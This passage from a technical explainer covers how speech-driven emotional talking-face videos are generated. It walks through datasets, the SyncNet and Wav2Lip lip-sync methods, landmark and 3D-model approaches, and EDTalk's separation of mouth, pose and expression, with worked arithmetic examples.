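# Emotional talking faces generated from speech: how they are made, how they are measured, and how they are misused

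## What does a talking-face system do, and why is emotion hard to add?

A talking face, usually called a "talking head" in research papers, is a computer-generated video of a person speaking. Most systems make one from a single picture, which determines whose face appears, and a recording of speech, which determines how the lips should move. The person in the picture may never have said the words, and the voice can be someone else's. Some systems also take an emotion as input, so a user can ask for the same sentence spoken happily or angrily.

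Talking-face systems can be used for dubbing, where software redraws an actor's mouth to match a soundtrack in a new language. According to *Towards Generating Ultra High Resolution Talking Face Videos With Lip Synchronization* (2023), earlier methods either handled many different people but fell short at high resolution, or did not extend to many people. *From Pixels to Portraits* (Gowda, Pandey and Gowda, 2023) also lists film and game production, video calls, education and assistive communication as applications. A video call needs speed and a stable likeness, a film studio cares more about resolution and control, and an assistive tool needs readable lips and a clear emotion.

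Talking-face systems are older than deep learning. *Video Rewrite* (Bregler, Covell and Slaney, 1997) sorted existing footage of a speaker by speech sound, then re-ordered the mouth images to fit a new soundtrack. *Synthesizing Obama* (Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) trained a neural network on about 17 hours of Barack Obama's addresses to match his mouth movements to sound. It worked very well, but only for Obama. The same year, Chung, Jamaludin and Zisserman animated still pictures of people their network had never seen, and "one-shot" systems, which need only one picture of anyone, soon became the norm. Wav2Lip (2020) then made accurate lip movement available for almost any face.

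Emotional expression lagged behind lip-syncing. In *MEAD* (2020), Wang, Wu and colleagues complained that the best systems matched lips to sound perfectly but left the rest of the face blank or gave it an expression that didn't fit the speech.

### From portrait to frames

Suppose a user gives a talking-face system a portrait of a woman with a neutral expression, a five-second recording of a colleague saying "The meeting has moved to Thursday", and the instruction "angry". At 30 frames a second, the system must generate a sequence of 150 images of the woman saying that sentence angrily. Nearly all systems do this in three stages.

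The first is encoding, in which one network turns the portrait into a list of numbers that describes the face, and another does the same for the sound. *EDTalk* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a system that controls mouth, head pose and expression separately, uses typical sizes. It samples the audio 16,000 times a second and measures its strength in 80 frequency bands once every 200 samples, so the five-second sentence becomes a grid of 400 columns by 80 rows. Each picture becomes a code of 512 numbers. The network uses such codes to describe a face or a movement before it draws anything, and the space of all possible codes is called the latent space.

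Next the system maps sound to motion. For every frame it has to work out where the lips, jaw, brows and head should be. Some systems express the answer as facial landmarks, which are marked points such as the corners of the lips. Others use the coefficients of a 3D face model, or more latent codes. In the last stage a generator network draws each frame from the encoded portrait and the predicted motion. Many systems then add a clean-up pass for teeth, skin texture and flicker. In the notation of Gowda and colleagues, with the emotion $e$ written out as a separate input, the whole chain is

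$$z_s = E_s(I), \quad z_a = E_a(A), \quad m = M(z_s, z_a, e), \quad V = G(z_s, m),$$

where $I$ is the portrait, $A$ the audio, $m$ the motion and $V$ the finished video.

There are several ways to add an instruction such as "angry" to this chain. Wang and colleagues built a simple version in 2020. Their system receives two lists of zeros and ones, one for the emotion and one for its intensity. Each list contains a single 1, which marks the chosen emotion or level. One branch of the system predicts the position of the mouth from the audio. Another takes the neutral portrait and the two lists and redraws the upper face as angry. A third network merges the two halves of the face.

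Developers train the network on real video clips, so no one has to describe this motion by hand. They give the network one picture of the speaker and the clip's soundtrack, then penalise it for every difference between the frames it generates and the real ones.

Speech-driven talking faces are often confused with two related techniques. A face swap puts one person's face on another person in existing footage, so the head movement, the timing and most of the acting come from the original performer. Video-driven animation starts from a still portrait, as a talking face does, but copies its motion from a video of somebody else. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy and Analysis of Talking Head Synthesis* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) expresses the difference between video-driven and audio-driven systems in two formulas. Let $R$ be the system's description of the portrait and $T$ the step that deforms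 it. With a driving video the result is $T(R, f)$, where $f$ is the pose and expression that the system reads off a video frame. With audio $A$ it is $T(R, C(M(A)))$, where $M$ measures the sound and $C$ converts those measurements into control signals for a face. Video-driven systems don't need $C$, because the video already shows the motion, and most of the difficulties described below arise in $C$. Some systems combine the two approaches. EDTalk accepts either kind of input, and a user can take the lip movements from an audio recording and the expression from a video of another person.

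### One recording fits many correct videos

Speech tightly constrains how the lips move. Anyone who says "meeting" must close their lips for the *m*, and a viewer notices if they stay open. But the sound of "The meeting has moved to Thursday" doesn't determine whether the speaker nods on "moved", tilts her head, or blinks. If she were filmed saying it ten times, her lips would move in nearly the same way each time, but her head would move differently, and all of those movements would be right.

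A network that learns by matching real footage has trouble when the same words can go with different movements. *Audio2Head* (2021) describes the typical failure. One performer moves the head from left to right, and another moves it from right to left on the same words. Because the network is trained to match both, it keeps the head nearly still.

A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that half the speakers in the training footage turn 10 degrees one way on a certain phrase and half turn 10 degrees the other way. The network must predict a single angle $\theta$, and training penalises the square of its error. Its average penalty is

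$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 10)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + 10)^2 = \theta^2 + 100,$$

which is smallest at $\theta = 0$. The best answer, by this measure, is to stare straight ahead, which not one of the speakers did.

Expression suffers in the same way, if less drastically, since the voice does carry some emotion. A network that has heard similar sentences from bored, amused and irritated speakers does best by drawing something in between. That probably explains part of the impassiveness that Wang and colleagues complained of. (Only part, because most of the available footage shows calm people to begin with.)

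One solution is to let the system produce many different performances. Tan and colleagues have their system learn the range of head movements that go with a stretch of speech and then draw one at random, so the same portrait and recording give a different but plausible performance each time. An emotion label also helps, by supplying information that the audio may lack, but it still leaves several possibilities. The woman in the portrait can be angry with a fixed glare or with a toss of the head. Any test that compares her frame by frame with one real recording will therefore give a good performance a lower score for differing from that recording.

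### Emotion changes the mouth too

The mouth shows emotion as well as speech, so a system can't simply put emotion in the brows and eyes, put speech in the mouth, and combine the results. The 2020 system of Wang and colleagues came close to assuming that emotion and speech could be separated this way. As a result, the audio alone determines what emotion the lips show, which they list as the system's first limitation. Given a calm recording and the instruction "angry", the system produces an angry brow above a calm mouth.

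In real faces, speech and emotion both move the mouth. Tan and colleagues point out that people raise the corners of their lips when speaking happily and lower them when speaking sadly. The muscles that do this also shape speech. The vowel in "moved" is made with the lips rounded and pushed forward, while a broad smile stretches them sideways. People compromise without thinking, flattening the vowel slightly and smiling slightly less. A network has to learn this compromise for every pairing of sound and emotion, and its training data will contain few examples of most pairings.

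EAMM (2022), an earlier emotional system, copies expressions from a reference clip. It hides the clip's mouth and takes the emotion from the upper face only, which Tan and colleagues think is why its expressions are weak. But copying the whole face would also copy the clip's mouth movements, which match different words.

Tan and colleagues switched off parts of their system to measure the conflict between expressing emotion and synchronising the lips. With lips and head pose active but no expression module, an emotion classifier recognised the intended emotion in about 17% of clips, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight emotions. The full system reached 67%, but its SyncNet confidence, an automatic lip-synchronisation score on which higher is better, fell from 8.47 to 8.12. They call this a deliberate trade-off. The loss in synchronisation is small by these numbers, though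 they come from one system and four test speakers.

### Where the footage comes from

A network can learn such compromises only from footage of people speaking with emotion, and there is little of it. Of the three datasets that recur throughout the field, only MEAD (Wang and colleagues) was recorded for emotional speech. *Flow-Guided One-Shot Talking Face Generation With a High-Resolution Audio-Visual Dataset* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced HDTF, which was collected for picture quality. *VoxCeleb2* (Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman, 2018) was intended mainly for recognising people by voice.

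| Dataset | Speakers | Hours | Source | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEAD | 60, of whom 43 accessible | about 39 per camera angle | actors in a laboratory | eight categories, three intensities |
| HDTF | over 300 | about 16 | YouTube, 720p or 1080p | mostly neutral |
| VoxCeleb2 | 6,112 | 2,442 | YouTube videos of celebrities | no labels |

VoxCeleb2 has more than sixty times as many hours as MEAD has from any one camera. To build it, Chung and colleagues searched YouTube for each celebrity's name plus the word "interview", then used software to keep only the parts where that person was visibly the one speaking. No comparable shortcut exists for emotion. Wang and colleagues say that web video is easy to collect in bulk, but its quality varies and people disagree about what emotion it shows. They say studio recording fixes both problems but costs much more.

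Their procedure gives an idea of the effort involved. They recruited people with acting experience and auditioned them by having them imitate a professional actor's expressions. Before recording, each speaker went through training and a session to evoke strong emotion. Most then performed the weak version of an emotion first, the strong version second and the medium one last, because the medium level is easier to perform once an actor knows both extremes. A supervising team rejected any clip with a pause, a slip of the tongue or the wrong intensity.

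Each actor in MEAD read 30 sentences in each of seven emotions (anger, disgust, contempt, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) at three intensities, plus 40 neutral sentences. That makes 670 performances per person and 40,200 for all 60 actors. The headline figure of 281,400 clips is seven times as large because seven cameras filmed each performance.

Even with all this care, the emotions are not always recognisable. Wang and colleagues showed silent clips of six of the actors to 100 volunteers, who picked the intended emotion 85% of the time. They recognised anger 91% of the time but neutral faces only 65%, because they confused neutral faces with weak versions of the other emotions. A generator that imitated MEAD perfectly would reproduce these ambiguities. The volunteers also recognised 74% of the emotions in videos from the 2020 system, but when asked to put three intensities of one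 emotion in order, they were right only about a fifth of the time, compared with one in six by guessing. They had trouble placing the middle level, but few mistook weak for strong.

Researchers also can't use all of MEAD. On the project page, Wang and colleagues announced a first release with 48 actors and promised the other 12 for about June 2021. In 2024, Tan and colleagues counted 43 accessible speakers. They followed earlier work in setting four aside for testing, which left 39 for training.

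Those people are a narrow sample. All were between 20 and 35 and spoke fluent English, the language of the recordings. A system that learns emotion from MEAD therefore gets no examples of children or older adults, or of how anger shapes the mouth in Mandarin or Arabic. VoxCeleb2 is broader, with 145 nationalities, but 29% of its speakers are from the United States and 61% are men. Its nationality labels record citizenship, which is a poor guide to ethnicity.

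Newer datasets have added more variety in faces and languages than in emotion. *SoulX-FlashHead* (2026) lists TalkVid, which has 1,244 hours of video from 7,729 speakers in 15 languages, and introduces VividHead, which has 782 hours filtered from about 10,000. The paper describes VividHead labels for language, ethnicity and age, but not for emotion.

Another gap in MEAD is that its actors hold their heads in much the same way whatever emotion they are acting. A network trained on this footage can learn that sadness lowers the corners of the mouth, but not that it also lowers the head. Tan and colleagues list this among the limitations of EDTalk, whose head movements don't take emotion into account. They say an emotion label would be easy to add to that part of the system once suitable footage has been recorded.

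## How are the lips made to follow the voice?

When the woman in the example closes her lips for the *m* of "meeting", a viewer should hear the sound at almost the same moment. *Out of time* (Chung and Zisserman, 2016) cites a broadcasting standard by which an average viewer notices when the sound is 45 milliseconds ahead of the picture or 125 milliseconds behind it. At 25 frames a second, each frame lasts 40 milliseconds, so lips that move two frames late put the sound 80 milliseconds ahead, which is enough to look wrong. *Perceptually Accurate 3D Talking Head Generation* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar limit for early sound, 50 milliseconds, but a looser one for late sound, 220 milliseconds.

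### Turning sound into numbers

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure readings, which makes a poor input, because two recordings of the same vowel can differ at nearly every reading. Most systems first convert it into a mel-spectrogram, the grid of frequency bands and time steps that EDTalk uses. The mel scale spaces the bands roughly as human hearing does. One common formula turns a frequency $f$ in hertz into

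$$m = 2595 \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

mels. By this formula the step from 100 to 200 hertz is worth 133 mels, while the step from 4,000 to 4,100 hertz is worth only 24. The bands are therefore narrow at low frequencies, where most of the differences between vowels lie, and wide at high ones. Meng and colleagues list pitch and loudness as other features that a system can extract from the voice.

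A mel-spectrogram still varies a great deal with the speaker, the microphone and the room, so many newer systems add a speech encoder already trained on a large collection of recordings. The encoder is often HuBERT (2021), whose developers hid stretches of unlabelled speech and trained the network to predict, from the surrounding sound, which of a few hundred sound categories belonged in each gap. The categories came from automatic clustering, so no transcripts were needed. This training taught the network a good deal about which sounds make up a language, whoever is speaking.

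But HuBERT's training includes no faces. Fu, Ni and Zhou (2025), in *Dual Audio-Centric Modality Coupling for Talking Head Generation*, argue that such encoders capture the content of speech but miss its connection to lip movement, while the small audio encoder in Wav2Lip captures lip movement but works poorly on unfamiliar voices. They combined the two types. On recorded speech, Wav2Lip still had the higher SyncNet confidence, 8.93 against 8.17 for the combined system. On speech from a text-to-speech program, the combined system scored higher, 7.17 against 6.38, which fits their explanation.

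### Sounds and mouth shapes

Phonemes are the smallest sounds that distinguish one word from another. Their visible counterparts are visemes, the characteristic shapes of the face during speech. There are fewer visemes than phonemes because much of what produces a sound is hidden from a camera. "Pat", "bat" and "mat" begin with the same closed lips, but the vocal cords start to vibrate earlier for *b* than for *p*, and air escapes through the nose for *m*. The sounds *k* and *g* are made at the back of the mouth, so they are hard to see on the lips.

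This makes lip reading harder, but it helps a generator, which can draw the right mouth without identifying which of the three words was spoken. The difficulty is that one phoneme can also have several shapes. Most people round their lips for the *s* of "soon" and spread them for the *s* of "seen", in anticipation of the vowel. Lee and colleagues add that the size and shape of the opening vary from person to person and moment to moment, and that the jaw moves further as speech gets louder. A fixed table with one mouth picture per phoneme would miss these differences, so developers usually give the network a short window of sound around each frame and let it learn the shapes from video.

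### SyncNet: learning which sounds and mouths belong together

A developer who wants accurate lip movements needs an automatic way to check whether they match the voice. Chung and Zisserman built one, now called SyncNet, to correct television broadcasts in which the sound and picture were out of sync.

SyncNet has two encoders. One receives five consecutive greyscale pictures of a mouth, which cover 0.2 seconds. The other receives the matching 0.2 seconds of sound as 13 numbers for each of 20 time steps, a format related to the mel-spectrogram but more compact. Each encoder outputs 256 numbers, and the distance $d$ between the two lists measures how badly the mouth and sound match.

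The training material was about 600 hours of BBC News, with no labels at all. Chung and Zisserman assumed that broadcasts are mostly in sync, so any five frames and their own sound made a true pair. For a false pair they kept the frames and shifted the audio by up to two seconds within the same clip. Had they taken the false audio from a different clip, the network could have succeeded by noticing that a man's voice didn't go with a woman's face. With the same speaker in both pairs, only the timing differs. For $N$ pairs the network minimises

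$$E = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\,y_n d_n^2 + (1 - y_n)\max(\text{margin} - d_n,\, 0)^2\,\right],$$

where $y_n$ is 1 for a true pair and 0 for a false one. A true pair costs more the further apart its two codes lie. A false pair costs something only while its codes are closer than the margin. If the margin were 10, a false pair at distance 4 would contribute 36 to the sum and one at distance 12 would contribute nothing.

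Some of the broadcasts contained dubbed speech, so Chung and Zisserman trained the network once, used it to remove pairs labelled as matching that lay far apart, and trained it again on the rest. To find the timing error in a new video, they shifted the sound by up to a second in either direction and looked for the smallest distance. A single 0.2-second sample gave an acceptable answer 81% of the time, and averaging over a whole clip raised that to more than 99%. Single samples fail partly because people pause, and a closed mouth matches any silence.

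### Wav2Lip: a frozen judge

SyncNet can only assess a video, but Wav2Lip made that assessment part of a generator's training. The Wav2Lip paper, *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues, 2020), attributes the poor lips of earlier systems to training them to copy real footage pixel by pixel. The lips fill less than 4% of the picture, so a network reduces its total error fastest by improving the skin, hair and background. In one earlier design, the lips began to move properly only around the eleventh of twenty passes through the data.

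That earlier system, LipGAN, included a second network to check synchronisation. This network processed one frame at a time and was trained alongside the generator. It detected mismatched pairs only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Prajwal and colleagues replaced it with a deeper version of SyncNet that takes colour images. They trained it on 29 hours of real video until it was about 91% accurate, then froze it so that training the generator would not change it.

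The judge's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 73.6% when it went on learning from generated frames instead of being frozen. The researchers attribute this to the many visual flaws in early generated faces. In their account, a judge that trains on these faces learns to detect flaws and neglects timing, so it passes any real face as synchronised, whatever the sound. The length of the window mattered too, though less. A frozen judge reached 79.3% with one frame and 87.4% with three.

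The generator receives the speech and two pictures of the speaker. One is the frame to be redrawn, with its lower half blacked out. The other, during training, comes from a random moment in the same video, so copying its mouth doesn't help. Once the generator has drawn five frames in a row, the judge turns their lower halves into a code $v$ and the sound into a code $s$. The synchronisation loss is the negative logarithm of the cosine similarity between them:

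$$P_{\text{sync}} = \frac{v \cdot s}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert s \rVert}, \qquad E_{\text{sync}} = -\log P_{\text{sync}}.$$

(The published formula also includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) Neither code has negative entries, so $P_{\text{sync}}$ lies between 0 and 1, and Prajwal and colleagues treat it as the probability that the pair is in sync.

Real codes have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the sound has the code $s = (4, 3, 0)$ and the generated mouth has the code $(3, 4, 0)$, both of length 5. Then $P_{\text{sync}} = (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.96 = 0.04$. A mouth with the code $(0, 3, 4)$ gives $P_{\text{sync}} = 9/25 = 0.36$ and a loss of 1.02, about 25 times as much. The logarithm also makes the loss steeper as the match gets worse, so the worst mouths receive the strongest correction.

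In the final version, this loss has a weight of 0.03, against 0.90 for pixel differences and 0.07 for a third penalty on unrealistic faces. The third penalty was added because mouths came out slightly blurry without it. The network behind this penalty does learn from generated frames, since its only purpose is to find visual flaws. When fourteen people compared versions of dubbed video clips, the two variants of Wav2Lip together received about 95% of the votes. LipGAN received fewer votes than the original clips with mismatched lips, presumably because viewers preferred a sharp picture that was out of sync to a damaged one that was only roughly in sync.

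### Landmarks and 3D models

Wav2Lip turns sound into pixels through latent codes that people can't interpret. The other main approach uses one network to predict facial landmarks or a 3D face model from the sound, and another to turn that prediction into pixels.

*MakeItTalk* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2020) predicts 68 facial landmarks, which is much easier than predicting millions of pixels. The system first uses voice conversion tools to separate what is said from who is speaking. One branch uses the content, in windows of 0.3 seconds, to move the lips and jaw. A second branch combines the content with the speaker's identity to add expression and head movement. It uses windows of about four seconds because head movements last far longer than consonants. Six hours of Barack Obama's addresses were enough to train the first branch, and the second was trained on 67 speakers from VoxCeleb2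 to provide variety.

The network predicts how far each landmark moves from its starting position, so the same movements can animate a sketch, a manga character or a painting. For drawings, the system divides the face into triangles between landmarks and stretches the triangles. For photographs, it uses a network that redraws the entire image. Zhou and colleagues admit that a moving head often distorts the background in these redrawn photographs.

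SadTalker uses a 3D face model instead. Zhang, Cun and colleagues (2023), in *SadTalker*, write a face as

$$S = \bar{S} + \alpha U_{\text{id}} + \beta U_{\text{exp}},$$

where $\bar{S}$ is an average face, the 80 numbers in $\alpha$ adjust it to a particular person, and the 64 numbers in $\beta$ set the expression. Rotation and position are separate, so the system can turn the head without touching the mouth. With landmarks it can't do that cleanly, since every point shifts when the head turns. One network predicts $\beta$ from the sound, and another draws a plausible head movement at random.

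Zhang and colleagues trained the first network on expression coefficients measured from Wav2Lip animations of each clip's opening frame. Coefficients from the real footage worked less well because they also contain smiles and other movements that the words don't determine. Training on them lowered SyncNet confidence from 7.29 to 6.57. With the Wav2Lip coefficients, however, the face shows the same emotion throughout. The 3D model also has no coefficients for teeth or eyes, and the teeth sometimes come out badly.

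### Straight through latent codes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Pose-Controllable Talking Face Generation by Implicitly Modularized Audio-Visual Representation*, argue that landmarks and 3D models are estimates that go wrong when a face is turned far to the side or badly lit. Their system, PC-AVS, uses neither. It alters the colours and perspective of the training frames so that they reveal little about identity, then splits what remains into a code for the mouth and a code for the head's pose. The pose code has just 12 numbers, enough for a rotation matrix (nine), a position (two) and a scale (one). The numbers are not forced to take on those meanings, but such a small code has little room for anything else. When the system runs, it takes the mouth movements from the sound and the head pose from a second video.

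PC-AVS learns its mouth code much as SyncNet does, by picking out the true sound for a mouth from among false ones. Tan and colleagues point out that similar sounds share a mouth shape, so some of the "false" sounds also fit the mouth, and training pushes apart codes that should be close. SyncNet's shifted pairs must sometimes have the same problem, when the shifted sound is a similar syllable.

In the SadTalker paper, Zhang and colleagues tested all four systems on 346 clips from HDTF. Identity similarity is 1 when the face matches the portrait exactly, and FID is a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. For the last column, 20 viewers picked the system with the best lip synchronisation out of six.

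| System | Route | SyncNet confidence | Identity similarity | FID | Votes for best lips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Lip | direct | 10.22 | 0.85 | 21.7 | 16% |
| PC-AVS | direct | 9.05 | 0.68 | 69.1 | 18% |
| MakeItTalk | landmarks | 5.11 | 0.84 | 28.2 | 6% |
| SadTalker | 3D face model | 7.29 | 0.84 | 22.1 | 39% |
| Real video | none | 8.21 | 1.00 | 0 | not included |

The direct systems have the best lip scores, higher even than real video, which is a reason to be wary of the score. Wav2Lip has an advantage in picture quality because it redraws only the mouth area and leaves the rest of the portrait unchanged. PC-AVS visibly changes the person. *Audio-Driven Talking Face Generation with Diverse yet Realistic Facial Animations* (2023) reports the same weakness, but rates PC-AVS above MakeItTalk for lips and head movement. Viewers preferred SadTalker, though Zhang and colleagues suspect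 that blurry or motionless faces put people off the direct systems even when the question was only about lips. The comparison also comes from the SadTalker paper itself and used a small panel.

Developers can inspect and edit an explicit description, and can add head movement more easily. But the description discards detail. *CP-EB* (2023) calls landmarks and 3D models inadequate for fine facial details and microexpressions, and Tan and colleagues note that errors accumulate when two networks are trained separately. The direct route keeps the detail, but its codes are hard to separate and control.

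### What newer systems have kept

Both routes are still in use. *MoDiT* (2025) predicts 3D motion coefficients, but with a diffusion transformer, a generator that refines random noise step by step. *PC-Talk* (2025) describes the same two stages, audio-to-motion and motion-to-image, and offers separate controls for lip movement and emotion. *ESGaussianFace* (2026) builds the emotional face itself in 3D from many small, soft-edged blobs called Gaussians. EDTalk takes the direct route, using an audio encoder to predict mouth movements in latent space.

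Researchers still use this kind of judge too. Fu and colleagues train their lip-related audio encoder with one. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Convolutional SyncNet*, returned to a convolutional design like the original because newer versions gave scores that were hard to interpret or struggled with large images. Lee and colleagues applied the idea to 3D faces, where developers usually train a system to match the recorded position of each point on the lips. Lee's team first learned a shared code for speech and ordinary video, then froze the speech half and trained a 3D encoder to match it. Developers can add the result to an existing system as an extra loss, much as Prajwal and colleagues did with their judge in 2020.

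## How does EDTalk separate mouth movement, head pose and emotion?

A single latent code usually mixes mouth, head and expression, so a change to one disturbs the others. EDTalk separates these three kinds of movement within the latent space. Tan and colleagues presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024 and released the code and trained models. They say it achieves "complete decoupling". Their tests and a later paper with the same first author support only the weaker claim that the separation is useful, though incomplete.

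### A shared reference face

Suppose a user wants the woman in the portrait to hold her head like a man in a video frame. The obvious method is to compute the movement that leads from her picture to his. That movement depends on both pictures, though, and a thousand pictures make nearly a million ordered pairs. EDTalk takes a shortcut from *Latent Image Animator* (2022), which assumes a common reference face and splits the movement in two. One part leads from the portrait to the reference, and the other from the reference to the driving frame. A thousand pictures then need only 2,000 movements, one into the reference and one out of it for each picture. In symbols,

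$$f^{i \to d} = f^{i \to r} + f^{r \to d},$$

where $i$ is the portrait, $d$ the driving frame and $r$ the reference. Nobody draws the reference face or decides what it looks like. It is a meeting point in latent space that emerges from training.

The encoder computes $f^{i \to r}$ from the portrait. EDTalk's contribution lies in how it builds $f^{r \to d}$.

### Thirty-six directions of movement

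*Latent Image Animator* describes all facial movement with one set of vectors, each of which is a direction in latent space. EDTalk has three sets, called banks: 20 vectors for the mouth, 6 for head pose and 10 for expression. Every vector has 512 numbers, like the codes themselves. A movement is a weighted sum of the vectors in a bank, and EDTalk adds the three sums:

$$f^{r \to d} = \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i^m b_i^m + \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i^p b_i^p + \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i^e b_i^e.$$

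The vectors $b$ are the same for every person and video, and only the weights $w$ change from frame to frame. A small network for each bank computes its weights from the driving picture. All the motion in a frame is therefore described by 36 numbers, or 5,400 for the 150 frames of the five-second example. The three pictures can come from different people, so the woman can have one person's mouth movements, another's head pose and a third's scowl.

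Tan and colleagues also require all the vectors to be orthogonal, meaning that any two have a dot product of zero, whether they come from the same bank or different banks.

A toy version with four numbers instead of 512 shows the arithmetic. Let the mouth bank hold the single vector $b^m = (1, 1, 0, 0)$ and the pose bank $b^p = (1, -1, 0, 0)$. The expression bank holds $b_1^e = (0, 0, 1, 1)$ and $b_2^e = (0, 0, 1, -1)$. The dot product of any two of these is zero. Say that an open mouth has weight 3 and a slight turn of the head has weight 1. The user also has two expression clips, an angry one with weights $W_1^e = (4, 1)$ and a surprised one with weights $W_2^e = (0, 3)$, and wants something between them. EDTalk blends the weights:

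$$W^e = \alpha W_1^e + (1 - \alpha) W_2^e.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ the blend is $(2, 2)$, and the whole movement is

$$3(1,1,0,0) + 1(1,-1,0,0) + 2(0,0,1,1) + 2(0,0,1,-1) = (4, 2, 4, 0).$$

If the portrait's own code is $(2, 0, 1, 3)$, the generator receives $(6, 2, 5, 3)$. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.75 makes the face angrier and changes the movement to $(4, 2, 4.5, 1.5)$. The first two numbers, which represent the mouth and the pose, do not change.

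Because the vectors are orthogonal, a dot product recovers each weight from the sum. For the mouth, $(4, 2, 4, 0) \cdot (1, 1, 0, 0) = 6$, and dividing by $b^m \cdot b^m = 2$ gives back the weight of 3. If the first expression vector were instead $(1, 0, 1, 1)$, which is not orthogonal to the mouth or pose vector, the same weights would produce $(6, 2, 4, 0)$. The same calculation would then give a mouth weight of 4 instead of 3 and a head-turn weight of 2 instead of 1, although the user had asked only for an expression.

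Some vectors in EDTalk's banks have a recognisable meaning. When Tan and colleagues varied one weight and kept the rest fixed, the mouth opened and closed, the head turned, or the face became happier, sadder or angrier, depending on the weight.

### From code to picture

EDTalk's generator has the same structure as the one in *Latent Image Animator*. *LIA-X* (2025) summarises that structure as "warp-render", meaning that the network first works out how far each part of the portrait should shift, then draws the shifted picture. The encoder also sends detailed features of the portrait directly to the generator, so the 512-number code needn't preserve all the fine detail.

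Expression has a second route into the picture. A small network called the Emotion Enhancement Module takes the expression sum and alters the portrait's detailed features before the generator uses them. If $x$ is one feature, $\mu$ its average over the picture and $\sigma$ its spread, the module replaces it with

$$f_s \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + f_b,$$

where $f_s$ and $f_b$ depend on the expression. With an average of 10 and a spread of 2, a value of 14 lies two spreads above average. If the expression sets $f_s = 3$ and $f_b = 5$, the new value is 11. This step matters a great deal. Without it, the share of clips in which a classifier recognised the intended emotion fell from 67.32% to 49.37%. So a good part of the emotion reaches the picture through this extra step, outside the tidy addition of three sums.

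### Swapping mouths to separate them from pose

Training has to determine which vectors open the mouth and which turn the head, because orthogonality alone doesn't. In the toy example, $b^m + b^p = (2, 0, 0, 0)$ and $b^m - b^p = (0, 2, 0, 0)$ are also orthogonal, but each mixes an open mouth with a turned head.

Tan and colleagues first train the encoder and generator on ordinary video, much as in *Latent Image Animator*, and freeze them. To separate mouth from pose, they then swap the mouths between two frames. If frame A has a turned head and an open mouth, and frame B has a straight head and a closed mouth, the swap gives one artificial picture with a straight head and an open mouth, and another with a turned head and a closed mouth. EDTalk reads the pose from the first picture and the mouth from the second, and the generator combines them. The result should match frame B. Combining the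 mouth from the first picture with the pose from the second should give frame A.

Training can measure any error in the rebuilt frames by comparing them with the originals. If the pose weights also encoded some of the pasted open mouth, the lips in the rebuilt frame B would be open, and training would penalise the difference. The penalties are based on individual pixels, the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the frame, and the output of a network trained to distinguish generated frames from real ones.

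Two further penalties support the exchange. The first penalizes errors in rebuilding unaltered frames from their own mouth and pose. Without it, emotion accuracy fell to 44.23%. The second compares the pose codes of an artificial picture and the original frame, and likewise their mouth codes. It equals $e^{-S}$, where $S$ is the cosine similarity of the two codes, so it falls from 1 for unrelated codes to 0.37 for codes that point the same way. Without it, accuracy was 54.34%.

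Pasted mouths leave visible patches of the wrong colour. Tan and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the encoder has already handled varied footage and the system also trains on many untouched frames. The drop without those frames is consistent with this explanation but doesn't measure the effect of the patches.

### Making the expression module supply the rest

Once the mouth and pose modules work well enough, Tan and colleagues freeze them. They then give the system a portrait and a driving frame that shows the same person with a different mouth shape, head pose and expression. The frozen modules can copy the driving frame's mouth shape and pose, but the face keeps the portrait's expression. Training now changes only the expression bank, its small network and the Emotion Enhancement Module, so these parts learn to reduce the remaining error by supplying what the frozen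 modules leave out.

Expressions usually change more slowly than mouth shapes, so EDTalk averages the expression code over several neighbouring frames. This removes some of the speech movement that the code might otherwise contain. A further penalty applies when the mouth module extracts different mouth shapes from the generated image and the driving frame.

Tan and colleagues give two reasons for separating mouth and pose before expression. A head moves as a rigid whole, which makes its pose easier to isolate than an expression, and mouths move more often than expressions change. The available footage also suits this order. The mouth and pose stage uses only HDTF, which shows neutral faces in varied head poses, and the expression stage adds MEAD.

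Tan and colleagues describe this training as free of external knowledge. That is fair for the mouth and pose stage, apart from the image-recognition network used in its losses. The expression stage, however, draws on a good deal of outside knowledge about what an expression is, because its most heavily weighted loss compares generated and real faces using two existing networks, one that reconstructs faces in 3D and one that recognises emotion.

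### From sound to weights

To animate the portrait from speech, EDTalk keeps the three banks but predicts their weights from sound instead of from a picture.

The mouth is the simplest case. An audio encoder and a single linear layer predict 20 weights per frame. The banks already contain the possible mouth movements, so the encoder only has to select from them. Tan and colleagues train the encoder and linear layer to match the weights the mouth module extracts from the real video and to reproduce the real picture, with Wav2Lip's synchronisation loss added. Without that loss, SyncNet confidence fell from 8.115 to 4.007.

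Head pose needs a different method, because the same sentence fits many head movements. EDTalk uses a normalising flow, a network that converts one probability distribution into another through reversible steps. During training, the flow turns real pose weights into numbers that should look like random draws from a bell curve. To generate a video, the system draws random numbers from the bell curve and runs the flow in reverse to produce pose weights. The speech influences the flow in both directions, so the head movements can follow its rhythm.

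Each step of the flow must be easy to undo. In EDTalk, a step standardises the pose weights, mixes them with an invertible matrix, then splits them into halves $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first half passes through unchanged. Together with the audio, it determines a shift $t$ and a scale $s$ for the second half, which becomes $(h_2 + t)s$. If $h_2 = 3$, $t = 1$ and $s = 2$, the result is 8. When reversing the step, the flow can compute the same $t$ and $s$ from the unchanged $h_1$ and the audio, and recover $8/2 - 1 = 3$. The network that computes $t$ and $s$ can be arbitrarily complicated because it never has to be inverted.

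The usual training rule for a flow is to make the real data as probable as possible. If the flow turns pose weights $w$ into $z$, given audio $a$, then

$$\log p(w \mid a) = \log p_Z(z) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial z}{\partial w} \right|.$$

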